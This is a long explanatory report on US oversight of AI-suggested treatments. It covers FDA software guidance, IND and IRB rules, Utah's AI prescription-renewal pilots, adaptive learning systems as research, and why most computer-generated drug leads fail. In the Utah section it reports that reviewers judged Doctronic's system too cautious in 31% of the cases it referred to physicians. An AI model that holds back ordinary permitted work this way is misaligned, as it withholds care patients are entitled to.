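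Whether a program qualifies for the exemption depends heavily on the evidence a doctor can see, as two of the FDA's examples show. One program ranks approved drugs for a patient's type of cancer and supplies the full reports of the clinical studies behind the ranking, so it qualifies. Another ranks treatments for depression from a similar database but does not supply the reports or identify the studies that best match the patient, so the FDA would regulate it as a device.

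If a program suggests a truly new use for a drug, there are no clinical studies of that use to show the doctor. The developer could show the published biology instead, as Every Cure can with its chain of links from drug to disease, though the score may not actually be based on that chain. The guidance also calls for information from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed papers and guidelines. Each link in the chain may come from such a source, even though no source supports the prediction itself.

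None of the FDA's examples deals with an untried use. On its face, the exemption is a better fit for a program that repeats standard advice than for one that proposes something new. But the guidance is not binding, and it allows developers to make independent review possible in other ways.

It is uncertain how two other parts of the guidance apply to patients who have run out of options. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency's examples are conventional, such as choosing an approved antibiotic, and it is unclear whether an untested last resort could be "clinically appropriate". The exemption also excludes time-critical decisions, because a doctor would not have time to check the software's reasoning. The law firm Covington's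 *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The exemption might well not cover a program advising doctors about someone as ill as Joseph Coates, who was in intensive care.

Whether a program that ranks drugs is a medical device depends on what its developer intends it to do, according to UMass Lowell's *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, guidance for the university's researchers. A nonprofit that uses scores to choose its next laboratory experiment is not advising anyone about a patient, but it might be if it offered the same scores to doctors choosing treatments. The FDA says that software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, though the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk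 products. A commercial version of the agents that Steve Brown built for his own cancer care could not use the exemption for clinicians' software, because it would make recommendations to patients.

The FDA has less oversight of software that designs drugs. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development covered AI that produces information for the agency's decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used in drug discovery. A company can therefore use a model like Omnii-1 to design a virus without showing the FDA how the model works, though the agency reviews the virus when someone wants to give it to a patient.

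A study can test the software as well as the drug. Investigators who want to know whether adalimumab helps people with Castleman disease are studying the drug, but if they also want to know whether the program's top choices work better than doctors' choices, they are studying the program too. NIH warns that an AI system under study may be an investigational device, in which case FDA rules and IRB review apply. According to UMass Lowell, the FDA must approve such a study before it starts if it poses a significant risk. If the investigators judge that the risk is not significant, the IRB decides whether they are right.

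IRB review can apply even when investigators never meet a patient. The FDA's rules do not distinguish between identifiable and anonymous data, and NIH advises that a study needs IRB review if it uses anonymous human data to train an algorithm to detect people who may develop a disease.

### One idea in four versions

Suppose an AI system proposes a treatment for a woman dying of a rare disease. Her doctors might use the idea in any of four ways.

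Her doctors could give her an approved arthritis drug off-label. Because they aim to treat her, they need neither an IND nor an IRB's approval. The hospital's pharmacy committee might want to discuss it, as happens under the University of Pittsburgh's policy, but federal law does not require that.

They could instead give the same drug to 20 people with her disease, under a protocol, to find out whether it works. That would be a clinical investigation, and it would need IRB review even if a private donor paid for it. A university team's trial might qualify for the IND exemption if it used the usual dose and the team had no plan to change the drug's label. The team would have to consider whether the drug is more dangerous for such sick patients than for people with arthritis, but the FDA accepts that a life-threatening disease can justify a risk that would be unreasonable for someone healthier.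 If the manufacturer sponsored the trial, the FDA would generally assume that the company wanted to change the label or the advertising, so the trial would need an IND.

If the AI system has designed a new molecule, the doctors need the FDA's permission to give it even to her alone, which they would probably seek through expanded access. Their purpose is the same as with the arthritis drug, but nobody has approved the molecule for any use.

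Finally, the AI system might propose a new operation. The FDA regulates drugs, devices and other products, but it does not approve operations. If the surgeon uses ordinary instruments in their usual way and is only trying to save this patient, there is no product for the FDA to authorize and no research for an IRB to review.

| Version | Research under the Common Rule's definition? | IND needed? | IRB review needed? | Outside review |
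|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved drug, one patient | No | No | No | None of this use, but the FDA has reviewed the drug for another |
| Same drug, protocol for 20 | Yes | Yes, unless exempt | Yes | IRB, and the FDA if the study needs an IND |
| New molecule, one patient | No, if the only aim is treatment | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for emergencies | FDA and IRB |
| New operation, one patient, no new device | No | No | No | Possibly none |

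Two of the four versions, the arthritis drug and the operation, need no approval from outside the hospital. The drug has already been through trials in other people, so the patient's doctors know its usual doses and side effects, but the operation may have no such history. The operation could also be the most dangerous of the four, and it is harder to stop partway than a course of pills.

The amount of outside review a proposal gets depends partly on whether it needs a new product, which is a poor guide to how risky it is. An article in Applied Clinical Trials describes an orthopedic surgeon who removes a benign tumor from a patient's thigh bone and strengthens the bone with hardware he has modified or designed himself. He sees this as doing his best for each patient, though he expects to repeat it and publish the results. The article concludes that he needs approval from both the FDA and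 an IRB, because the implant poses a significant risk and the plan has elements of research. If he had only cut or stitched the bone in a new way, the FDA would have had no device to consider.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In all four versions, a doctor decides whether to act on the AI system's idea. Utah's pilots, by contrast, let AI systems make prescribing decisions, but only about standard drugs.

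The company Doctronic signed the first agreement in October 2025. Its AI system may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In return, the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules against the company, including the ban on practicing without a license. The list of eligible drugs had 191 entries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Associated Press (2026) reported that officials later removed several drugs over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats.

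The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes a plan to reduce human oversight of the state's pilot in stages. At first, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Clinicians then review renewals soon after the system issues them, and eventually check only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare, however, describes the second stage as a check of only 10% of cases. The state wrote its response in April, after 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged it to suspend the pilot. It refused, partly because physicians were still reviewing every decision.

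During the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of them considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. This is a somewhat lenient measure, since only one doctor had to agree. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Even at 97%, neither doctor would have endorsed 30 of every 1,000 renewals, which matters more once nobody checks each renewal in advance. Reviewers also thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them instead of renewing.

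Two later pilots limit the risk in different ways. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric prescriptions, but only for stable patients who have not been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. Nolla Health's system, which launched in the fall of 2026, can write first prescriptions, but only for topical acne treatments. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system can only choose from preapproved options (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients.

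None of these systems can propose an untested treatment. Doctors already know what an acne cream or a blood-pressure pill does, so the pilots test whether software can safely decide who should get one. With adalimumab for Castleman disease, the uncertainty was about the drug, and human doctors made the decision. A rule requiring ethics review for every AI decision would cover thousands of routine refills, while a rule aimed only at autonomous systems would miss the Castleman case.

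The pilots raise the question of whether the software is a device. Utah can suspend its own licensing rules but not federal law, as the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) leaves Nolla subject to federal requirements. According to an analysis from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Doctronic's system meets the FDA's definition of a device. That seems right, at least for the later stages, when the system issues renewals before any doctor has reviewed its reasoning. Nolla's system raises a further problem because it analyzes photographs of patients' faces, and the FDA's guidance counts images taken for dermatology as medical images. The FDA had not commented publicly on the Doctronic pilot when Penn LDI's analysis appeared, and in July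 the Associated Press described the agency's approach as hands-off.

There is also some doubt about whether software can legally prescribe at all. The University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* asks whether AI prescribing could amount to misbranding, a federal offense that can include dispensing a prescription drug without a valid prescription. Gerke also asks whether federal law reserves prescribing for licensed humans. The answer would matter even more if a future pilot let an AI system choose drugs for untested uses, because the off-label rule applies only to the practice of medicine. If an AI system's prescribing did not count as medical practice, giving even an approved drug on its orders could be an experiment under FDA rules.

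## When do many individual treatments become a study?

Suppose an AI system suggests the same off-label drug to 40 doctors, each treating one patient with the same rare disease. The drug is untested for that disease, but each doctor checks the suggestion and prescribes the drug because it looks like her patient's best chance. None of the doctors is trying to learn anything beyond her own case. However, the company that developed the system systematically records all 40 outcomes and uses them to update its model.

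Under the US definition, whether an activity is research depends on what it is designed to do, but the definition does not specify whose design counts. For an AI-proposed treatment, it could be the doctor's, the hospital's or the developer's.

### Whose design counts?

The argument for focusing on the doctor is that she decides whether to prescribe the drug. She knows the patient, could have ignored the suggestion, and would have prescribed the drug even if the developer had never asked about the outcome. On this view, the 40 prescriptions are ordinary off-label care, like adalimumab for Castleman disease. But each doctor treats only one of these patients, so all 40 could truthfully say they were only providing care, even while supplying the data for someone else's study.

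A hospital's intent matters if the hospital bought the system and told its doctors to follow it, especially if it wanted to find out whether the system worked. But if the 40 patients are in 40 different hospitals, each hospital has only one off-label prescription, which is not unusual.

Only the developer can see all 40 cases. It decides which outcomes to collect and how to use them for later patients, which comes close to a systematic investigation. But the developer doesn't treat any of the patients, and studying the results of a treatment can't be enough to make the treatment research. Otherwise, reviewing old medical records would turn years of ordinary care into research after the fact.

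The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for HHS, faced a similar problem in Michigan. Johns Hopkins University had designed a program to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters, and more than 100 intensive care units carried it out. The university argued that the hospitals were doing quality improvement, meaning they were trying to improve their own care. OHRP (2007) concluded instead that the program was research on human subjects and should have had IRB approval.

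OHRP relied heavily on what Johns Hopkins had written. The university's applications for ethics review and funding set out hypotheses and aims, and the published paper called the program a "study intervention". OHRP also rejected an exemption for research on existing records, because the records did not exist when the university applied in 2003. The hospitals collected them over the next two years.

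A year later, Johns Hopkins wanted to help hospitals in other states adopt the same program and to study the results. This time OHRP decided that the program was not research. In its letter to the project's leader, *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008), OHRP explained that the hospitals were adopting the program because they believed it worked. The question for each hospital was whether anyone had started the program for a research purpose, or whether it was "altered or controlled in some way to answer a research question". If any of the project leaders, safety leaders or physicians there said yes to either, the program would be part of the research at that hospital; otherwise, only the data collection could count as research.

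The Michigan decision suggests that a distant coordinator's design can make treatments part of a study, and the later letter suggests when it does. For the 40 patients, the prescriptions and the data collection are best judged separately. If the developer only records what happens after its system suggests a drug, the prescriptions are care, though the data collection may be research. If the developer changes the suggestions to answer a question, the prescriptions are part of a study, whatever the doctors intended.

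The precedent is an imperfect match because the catheter program already had a good record by 2008. OHRP's director told The Hospitalist that the Michigan hospitals had adopted it as a proven standard of practice. The drug in the 40-patient example is unproven, and HHS advises that a quality improvement project may be research if it introduces an untested treatment partly to gather evidence of how well it works. The developer might have that purpose even though the doctors don't.

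OHRP also put its question to people at the hospital, who could easily say why they were using a checklist. A doctor using an AI system may not know why it suggested one drug over another. She could sincerely answer "no" without knowing whether that was correct, so someone has to ask the developer as well.

### How IRBs count patients

Many IRBs start by counting patients. Duke University Health System's *Case Reports* (2023) treats a write-up of up to three patients as an educational activity and a larger one as research. University of Tennessee Health Science Center's *Case Studies/Reports* sets the limit at five, as Woman's Hospital (2026) usually does. A report on four patients would need IRB approval at Duke but not at Tennessee. Duke calls its limit "admittedly arbitrary" but reasons that a larger series ordinarily involves defining a research question and collecting data systematically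 to answer it.

These limits apply to writing up past cases, not to how many patients a doctor may treat. A planned experiment is research even if it involves few patients. Woman's Hospital warns that this is true even of a prospective study of one person.

Counting cases works poorly when they are scattered, as the 40 patients are. Each doctor could publish a report on her own patient without IRB approval. The developer's pooled data would exceed every hospital's limit, but the developer may not belong to a hospital or have an IRB. If the developer is privately funded, the Common Rule may not cover it either, although the FDA's rules could apply if the software is a device under study.

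The conventions can also reward weak evidence. Duke lets doctors describe at a conference how a treatment has worked "in my experience", or write an editorial about it, as long as they present it as personal opinion and leave out the supporting data. Lewis, a consultant to institutions on IRB policy, asks whether the word "systematic" in the federal definition of research encourages people who want to avoid an IRB to do sloppy science. It plausibly does, since a doctor who keeps careful records of 10 patients looks more like a researcher than one who only vaguely remembers them.

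Gretchen Parker, who co-chairs an independent IRB, wrote a post for PRIM&R, an association of research ethics professionals, about a scenario much like the 40-patient case. A chiropractor wants to build a database on a program of diet, hormones and more than 40 supplements for people with Alzheimer's disease. About 300 practitioners might each enter three or four patients they had already treated, and each would say they were prescribing the program anyway. Few would have enough patients to attract attention, but the database would cover about 1,000 people on a regimen that Parker considers dangerous for them.

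The timing of IRB review causes as much trouble as the number of treatments. Stephanie Solomon Cargill, an ethicist at Saint Louis University, said in Relias Media's *IRBs Can Learn to Deal With Medical Innovation Ambiguity* that her IRB had received several studies described as retrospective and minimal-risk. Reading old charts carries little risk beyond a loss of privacy, but the procedures recorded in them were "pretty risky" and outside the standard of care. Patients had already undergone those procedures when the IRB saw the studies.

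Cargill accepts that a doctor who tries something once or twice is innovating. She thinks a doctor who does it to many patients over a long period, and wants to publish the results as clinical research, should go to the IRB beforehand. Her group discussed allowing publication without prior review only in formats such as structured case reports and retrospective studies of fewer than five patients. A reader of Parker's post argued instead that an IRB cannot decide afterwards whether a treatment was accepted care. On this view, a department may change its usual care and study the charts later, with the hospital and the doctor accountable for the change. The reader has a point about the IRB's expertise, but a department could then avoid prior review of almost any treatment by first adopting it as usual care.

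HHS advises that planning to publish a quality improvement project is not enough to make it research, because people also publish accounts of things that are not research. A project can also be research when nobody plans to publish it. This matters for AI developers because they can build what they learn into a model instead of publishing it. UAMS, an academic medical center in Arkansas, warns that investigators who skip IRB review may lose the right to use or share their findings. The risk of being unable to publish is a serious deterrent for a professor, but much less so for a company that never meant to publish.

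### Does the system ever choose a treatment in order to learn?

Asking whether the system ever chooses a patient's treatment in order to learn something for other patients is a more useful test than counting patients. This is essentially OHRP's 2008 question applied to software.

Suppose the system is comparing two drugs. An estimated 30% of patients should improve on drug A, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The estimate for drug B is about 28%, but doctors have used it less, so its standard error is 15 points. A system that always picks the drug with the higher estimate will suggest A to everyone.

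Thompson sampling is a common method for learning while making decisions. For each patient, the system instead draws one plausible value for A and one for B from the bell curves around their estimates, then suggests the drug with the higher value. The gap between the estimates is 0.02, and its standard error is the square root of 0.05² + 0.15², or about 0.158. The gap is only 0.13 standard errors, so B gets the higher value about 45% of the time.

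Another common method adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that less-tested options get a chance. With a bonus of one standard error, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.43, and the system suggests B to everyone at first. For 40 patients, if the system does not update its estimates along the way, the methods compare as follows:

| How the system chooses | Patients given A | Patients given B | Expected number who improve |
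|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 40 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Thompson sampling | about 22 | about 18 | 11.6 |
| Best estimate plus one standard error | 0 | 40 | 11.2 |

Thompson sampling reduces the expected number of recoveries among these 40 patients by less than 0.5. But it could help later patients a great deal. Treating 18 people with B would cut the standard error of the estimate for B from 0.15 to about 0.09. If doctors eventually knew for certain which drug was better, about 35 in 100 patients would improve on average, compared with 30 if everyone got A.

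That is a good reason to run the comparison, but it is a reason to do research. A patient who gets B, the drug with the lower estimate, gets it because her result will be informative. The National Commission kept the word "solely" in its definition of practice but put "for the most part" in front of it, and a developer might argue that this allows a sacrifice of two percentage points. But the purpose of the sacrifice is to gain knowledge for other people, which is very close to the definition of research.

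In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) propose medical AI systems that update continually from patients' outcomes, users' feedback and experiments such as A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on different users. They suggest viewing each deployment as "a sort of local clinical trial". Their precedent is the adaptive trial, which investigators have run for more than 30 years. In these trials, a statistical model learns from each result and adjusts how it assigns later patients to treatments.

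Rosenthal and colleagues argue that adaptive trials ensure that no patient gets a treatment known to be inferior. Thompson sampling meets that standard here because nobody knows that B is worse. But patients usually expect more from their own doctor, who is supposed to pick the treatment that looks best for them. People in an adaptive trial have normally agreed to take part, and an IRB has reviewed how the trial assigns treatments. The 40 patients would have neither protection if their doctors mistook an experimental suggestion for the system's best guess.

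Randomness doesn't reliably show whether a system is choosing treatments in order to learn. NIH (2026) guidance on distinguishing quality improvement from research mentions treatments deliberately given to some patients and not others, through randomization or another process. A reviewer looking for that pattern would miss the bonus method, because it gives B to everyone. But a chatbot might suggest A to one doctor and B to another only because it generates text partly at random. That variation is not an experiment, though a developer could later study it.

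Doctors have always tried drugs to learn what works for a particular patient, and this remains care unless they also design the attempt to inform the treatment of other patients. Suppose a woman with a chronic disease switches from drug A to drug B for a month, and her doctor plans to switch her back if B fails. The doctor is choosing a drug to learn whether it works for her, and she stands to benefit from the answer for years.

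### Learning without choosing to

A system can learn a lot without ever choosing a treatment in order to learn. Suppose it always suggests the drug with the best estimate, and only one of the first 10 patients on A improves. The estimate for A falls to about 0.279, just below B's 0.28, so the 11th patient gets B. The first 10 patients' results changed the next patient's care, but the system suggested the drug that looked best at the time for each of them.

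Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024), in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, argue that this kind of learning is research too. They point out that training a model on patients' data is essentially the same process before and after its release, so if the original training was research, the later training should be as well. They also argue that in most cases a patient would benefit just as much from a "locked" system, which never changes and does not learn from her data, so the learning must be for other people. They make an exception for a device that learns only about its owner, such as an implant that predicts one person's seizures, provided it does not share what it learns.

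The comparison with a locked system is a good way to identify why the data are collected. It is a weaker reason to call the treatment itself research, because the patient would have received the same drug either way. OHRP drew this distinction in 2008, when it considered the infection program to be care and Johns Hopkins's analysis of the results to be research.

Sparrow and colleagues' stronger argument is that a company whose product improves with use has a reason to encourage doctors to use it when a patient does not need it. They think the temptation may be greatest with patients who have unusual symptoms or come from rare groups, because their data are especially valuable. Those are often the patients who might consider an untested drug. The developer might also want extra blood tests or clinic visits to measure outcomes. In either case, the goal of learning would affect patients' care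 even if the software always suggested the drug with the best estimate, so the test should cover the company's other decisions as well as its algorithm.

Not everyone accepts the research label. ELSIhub, an online bioethics library, lists a reply titled *Adaptive machine learning in medicine: Not human subjects research, not research at all*. Mitchell (2024) reports in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine* that Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer of a Boston hospital, proposes supervising adaptive systems much as senior doctors supervise trainees. Trainees learn from every patient without turning them into research subjects. But a trainee's mistaken lesson mostly affects that trainee's own practice, whereas an update to an adaptive system can change the advice that thousands of doctors receive.

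The timing of updates affects which patients can benefit from earlier results. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, distinguish systems that learn continuously from those that developers update in batches. If the developer waits for all 40 results before updating the system, none of the 40 patients benefits from the others' results. If the system learns continuously and the patients are treated one after another, the last suggestion could draw on 39 earlier outcomes. The US FDA can review a plan for future changes in advance, so the developer need not file a new application for each one. The European Union puts more emphasis on requirements that developers must meet before selling a system. Both approaches deal mainly with whether an updated product is still safe and accurate, and an approved update plan does not settle whether the patients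 are research subjects.

Even if passive learning counts as research, it may not count as research on human subjects. HHS advises that analyzing data does not involve human subjects if the investigators cannot readily identify the patients and did not get the data by treating or contacting them for research. A developer that receives anonymous outcomes from ordinary care may meet both conditions. A developer whose system suggested B in order to learn would have trouble meeting the second. Patients may also be hard to anonymize when only 40 people have taken a drug for a very rare disease. The FDA has separate rules, which make no exception for anonymous data.

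The choosing-to-learn test does not measure danger. A system that always suggests the drug with the best estimate could suggest a harmful drug for all 40 patients without experimenting on them. If developers had to seek review only when a system experiments, they might also avoid comparisons that would help patients. In the example, B has a 45% chance of being the better drug, but a system that always follows the best estimate will never try it as long as A performs about as well as expected. Collecting no outcomes would raise the fewest questions about research, but then none of the 40 doctors would be likely to learn that the drug was harming the other patients.

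## How likely is a plausible new treatment to work?

The Belmont Report defines practice partly by a reasonable expectation of success, but it doesn't specify how likely success must be. A drug taken straight from a computer's ranking may well have less than a 10% chance of working. Drugs that also pass laboratory tests and expert screening can have a considerably higher chance. Even so, doctors have adopted several treatments on much better evidence than a ranking, and trials later showed that the treatments did nothing or killed people.

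### Why most computer-generated leads are false

Every Cure scores 75 million drug-disease pairs. The rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose that one pair in 10,000 works, which makes 7,500 useful treatments. Suppose also that a model flags 80% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the almost 75 million other pairs. It will find 6,000 treatments that work, but it will also flag about 75,000 that don't. About 7% of the 81,000 flagged pairs will work.

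This imaginary model flags 0.1% of useless pairs (its false positive rate), and 93% of the pairs it flags are useless (its false discovery rate). A doctor who has received a suggestion needs to know the false discovery rate. *Evaluating the performance of drug-repurposing technologies* warns that developers can raise this rate by generating too many predictions.

Further checks help to the extent that they separate effective treatments from ineffective ones. Suppose a laboratory test passes 80% of the treatments that work and 10% of those that don't, while a panel of experts passes 70% and 30%.

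| Leads remaining | Work | Don't work | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,000 | 75,000 | 7% |
| After expert screening alone | 4,200 | 22,500 | 16% |
| After the laboratory test alone | 4,800 | 7,500 | 39% |
| After both | 3,360 | 2,250 | 60% |

The last row is accurate only if the experts and the laboratory make unrelated mistakes. If the experts like a drug because of the same published biology that led to the laboratory test, the second check adds less than the table shows.

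The result also depends heavily on the starting guess of one in 10,000, which nobody can check. Fewer than 1% of the flagged pairs would work if the true figure were one in 100,000, and about 44% would if it were one in 1,000.

Polanco and Newman (2025), in *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing*, ran a comparable test on real data. They mapped 8,946 known uses among about 4.4 million drug-disease pairs, hid a random tenth of them, and tested how well 16 algorithms could find the hidden uses. There was roughly one hidden use for every 4,900 candidate pairs, close to the odds in the example. The algorithm that scored highest on the most common measure ranked a hidden use above a random unconnected pair about 95% of the time, but its average precision, roughly the chance that one of its predictions is correct, was only 4.3%. The most precise algorithm had an average precision of 20%, and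 73% of its top 100 predictions were correct.

A suggestion from the very top of a list may therefore deserve much more confidence than one from slightly lower down. But the hidden uses were treatments doctors already knew. Finding them again is probably easier than finding a new use, because a drug's known uses tend to cluster in related diseases. The test also did not measure how often a prediction succeeds in a trial.

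Every Cure's staff don't treat a high score as a reason to prescribe. On the page where it publishes its scores, Every Cure cautions that they indicate "biological plausibility, not repurposing potential". Google Cloud's customer page, *Every Cure turns 4k existing drugs into a pipeline of new treatments*, reports that the staff reviewed the top 6,000 predictions in a year and started nine programs. Global Genes reports that a federal agreement will pay for preclinical studies of at least 20 leads and clinical trials of 10.

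Medical records offer another check, though a weaker one than it might appear. Researchers at Vanderbilt Health asked ChatGPT for the 20 most promising drugs to repurpose for Alzheimer's disease, then looked up patients over 65 who had taken any of the top 10. People on metformin, losartan or simvastatin had developed Alzheimer's less often. But people who take a drug for years differ from those who don't in many ways, including how healthy they were to begin with. Neither losartan nor simvastatin slowed the disease in randomized trials of people who already had it. The drugs might still help prevent Alzheimer's, but the records alone can't show whether they do.

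### Baricitinib and hydroxychloroquine

Two old drugs became famous within weeks of each other as candidates for treating COVID-19. An AI system helped find one, and people proposed the other.

In early February 2020, scientists at the London company BenevolentAI published a letter in *The Lancet* suggesting baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, as a treatment for the new coronavirus. They had searched a knowledge graph for approved drugs that might keep the virus out of lung cells. Baricitinib calms inflammation and blocks AAK1, an enzyme that helps some viruses enter cells.

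Randomized trials began that spring. In ACTT-2, run by the US National Institutes of Health, 1,033 hospital patients received the antiviral remdesivir plus either baricitinib or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Patients on baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days instead of eight. Within 28 days, 5.1% of patients on baricitinib and 7.8% on placebo had died, a difference that could have been due to chance. COV-BARRIER, a placebo-controlled trial of 1,525 patients, narrowly failed to show that fewer patients got worse on baricitinib, which was its main goal, but 8% died on baricitinib and 13% on placebo.

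The British RECOVERY trial then compared baricitinib plus usual care with usual care alone in 8,156 patients. Of those given baricitinib, 12% died, compared with 14% of those given usual care alone. Across all nine trials combined, baricitinib reduced deaths by about a fifth. The FDA approved it for COVID-19 in May 2022.

Baricitinib worked, as predicted, but perhaps for a different reason. Dexamethasone and tocilizumab, which also calm the immune system, reduce deaths from severe COVID-19 too, so baricitinib may have worked mostly by calming the immune system and not by keeping the virus out of cells. A reviewer in 2020 who found the AAK1 argument weak could have rejected a drug that turned out to save lives.

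Hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria and lupus, looked at least as promising against Covid-19. Its close relative chloroquine had stopped the virus from multiplying in monkey cells. In March 2020 a French team reported that 70% of treated patients had cleared the virus after six days, compared with 12.5% of untreated patients. The team had treated 26 people but left six out of the analysis, including three who went to intensive care and one who died. The journal retracted the paper in 2024.

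By then, doctors had long been prescribing the drug outside trials. The FDA authorized emergency use in hospitals on March 28, 2020. US specialists who rarely prescribed hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine wrote 1,143 new prescriptions in February and 75,569 in March, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This prescribing did not show whether hydroxychloroquine worked, but by June the RECOVERY trial had shown that it did not reduce deaths. Of 1,561 patients who got the drug, 27% died within 28 days, compared with 25% of 3,155 who got usual care. The FDA withdrew its authorization in June.

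One success and one failure aren't enough to show that AI systems choose better than people. Both drugs had a plausible mechanism and years of safety data. In March 2020 a careful doctor would have struggled to say which would work, and the odds were against either. More than 100 repurposed drugs entered COVID-19 trials in 2020 and 2021, according to Technology Networks' *Drug Repurposing Strategies, Challenges and Successes*. Four received FDA approval or emergency authorization, and US expert bodies recommended another 15 off-label, so fewer than one in five had earned any official support.

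### Two treatments that seemed too sensible to test

In the 1980s, oncologists had good reasons to think that very high doses of chemotherapy would save women with breast cancer. Higher doses killed more tumor cells in the laboratory. The main obstacle was damage to the bone marrow, which doctors could get around by removing some of a woman's marrow or stem cells beforehand and returning them afterwards. The first patients seemed to live much longer than women who had received standard treatment in earlier years. But these patients would have lived longer than average anyway, because doctors had chosen women who were fit enough to survive the procedure, and often women whose tumors had already shrunk with ordinary chemotherapy.

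An estimated 23,000 to 40,000 American women had the treatment from 1989 to 2001, only a small fraction of them in randomized trials. Insurers often refused to pay at first, but lawsuits and state laws forced many to. Once a woman could get a transplant at a nearby hospital, she had little reason to join a study that might assign her to standard treatment, so the trials took years to fill.

Most of the results came out in 1999 and 2000. In one US trial of 199 women whose cancer had spread, 32% of the transplant group were alive after three years, compared with 38% of those on conventional chemotherapy. In another trial, of 785 women whose cancer had reached many lymph nodes, the treatment killed 33 women in the high-dose group and none in the comparison group. The most encouraging trials came from the South African oncologist Werner Bezwoda, who admitted in 2000 that he had misrepresented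 his results. Berry and colleagues (2011) later pooled 15 trials with 6,210 women at high risk of relapse. The high doses delayed the return of cancer somewhat, which gave the theory some support, but the women did not live significantly longer.

The case for heart rhythm drugs was even simpler. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so cardiologists expected them to prevent deaths, and many prescribed them for that purpose. The US government funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test this expectation. The trial's planners thought harm was so unlikely that they originally chose a statistical test for benefit only.

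The CAST investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and randomized only those whose extra heartbeats were suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they had suppressed extra beats in every patient randomized.

An ordinary cardiologist could hardly have noticed the extra deaths. At the rates in CAST, about 1.7 of 20 such patients would die with the drugs and 0.7 without them, a difference of one death among people already known to be at risk of dying suddenly.

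A program that ranks drugs using the biomedical literature would probably not have caught the error either. In the mid-1980s, that literature linked extra heartbeats to sudden death and these drugs to fewer extra heartbeats, so a knowledge graph built from it would have contained a short, well-supported chain from drug to benefit.

### How AI-derived drugs have done in trials

Companies have now put enough AI-derived drugs into trials to allow a rough estimate of their success rate. Phase I trials mainly test safety, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase II trials provide early evidence of whether the drug works, and phase III trials test it in hundreds or thousands of patients.

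The most widely cited count of trial results for AI-proposed drugs, by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), includes repurposed drugs as well as new molecules. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 drugs had succeeded in phase I and four of 10 in phase II, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The phase I rate, nearly 90%, is well above the historical 40–65%, while the phase II rate of 40% is roughly the historical industry average. The phase II result looks better against the current industry average of 29% estimated by the data firm PitchBook and reported in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But with only 10 drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the data can't show whether AI helps in phase II.

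Newer figures follow the same pattern. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a 75% phase I success rate for AI-enabled programs at small companies over the latest three years. In phase II, these programs did about as well as similar programs without AI, and too few had finished phase III to analyze. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, only eight of which had completed phase II.

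The likely explanation is that the two phases test different things. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule behaves acceptably in the body, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, while phase II tests whether acting on the chosen biological process treats the disease. AI systems seem to be good at designing molecules, but they have not yet made it much easier to know which process to target. The phase I advantage is also disputed. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, critics say that most AI drug programs work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less common.

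When an AI system suggests an old drug, the relevant figure is the one for phase II. Earlier trials have already answered most of the phase I questions about adalimumab, for example. But nobody knew whether blocking TNF would help in Castleman disease, and AI-derived drugs have done no better than others on that sort of question. A treatment that passes phase II may still fail in phase III. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* cites a review of 640 phase III trials of new treatments, 54% of which failed, most often because the treatment did not work well enough.

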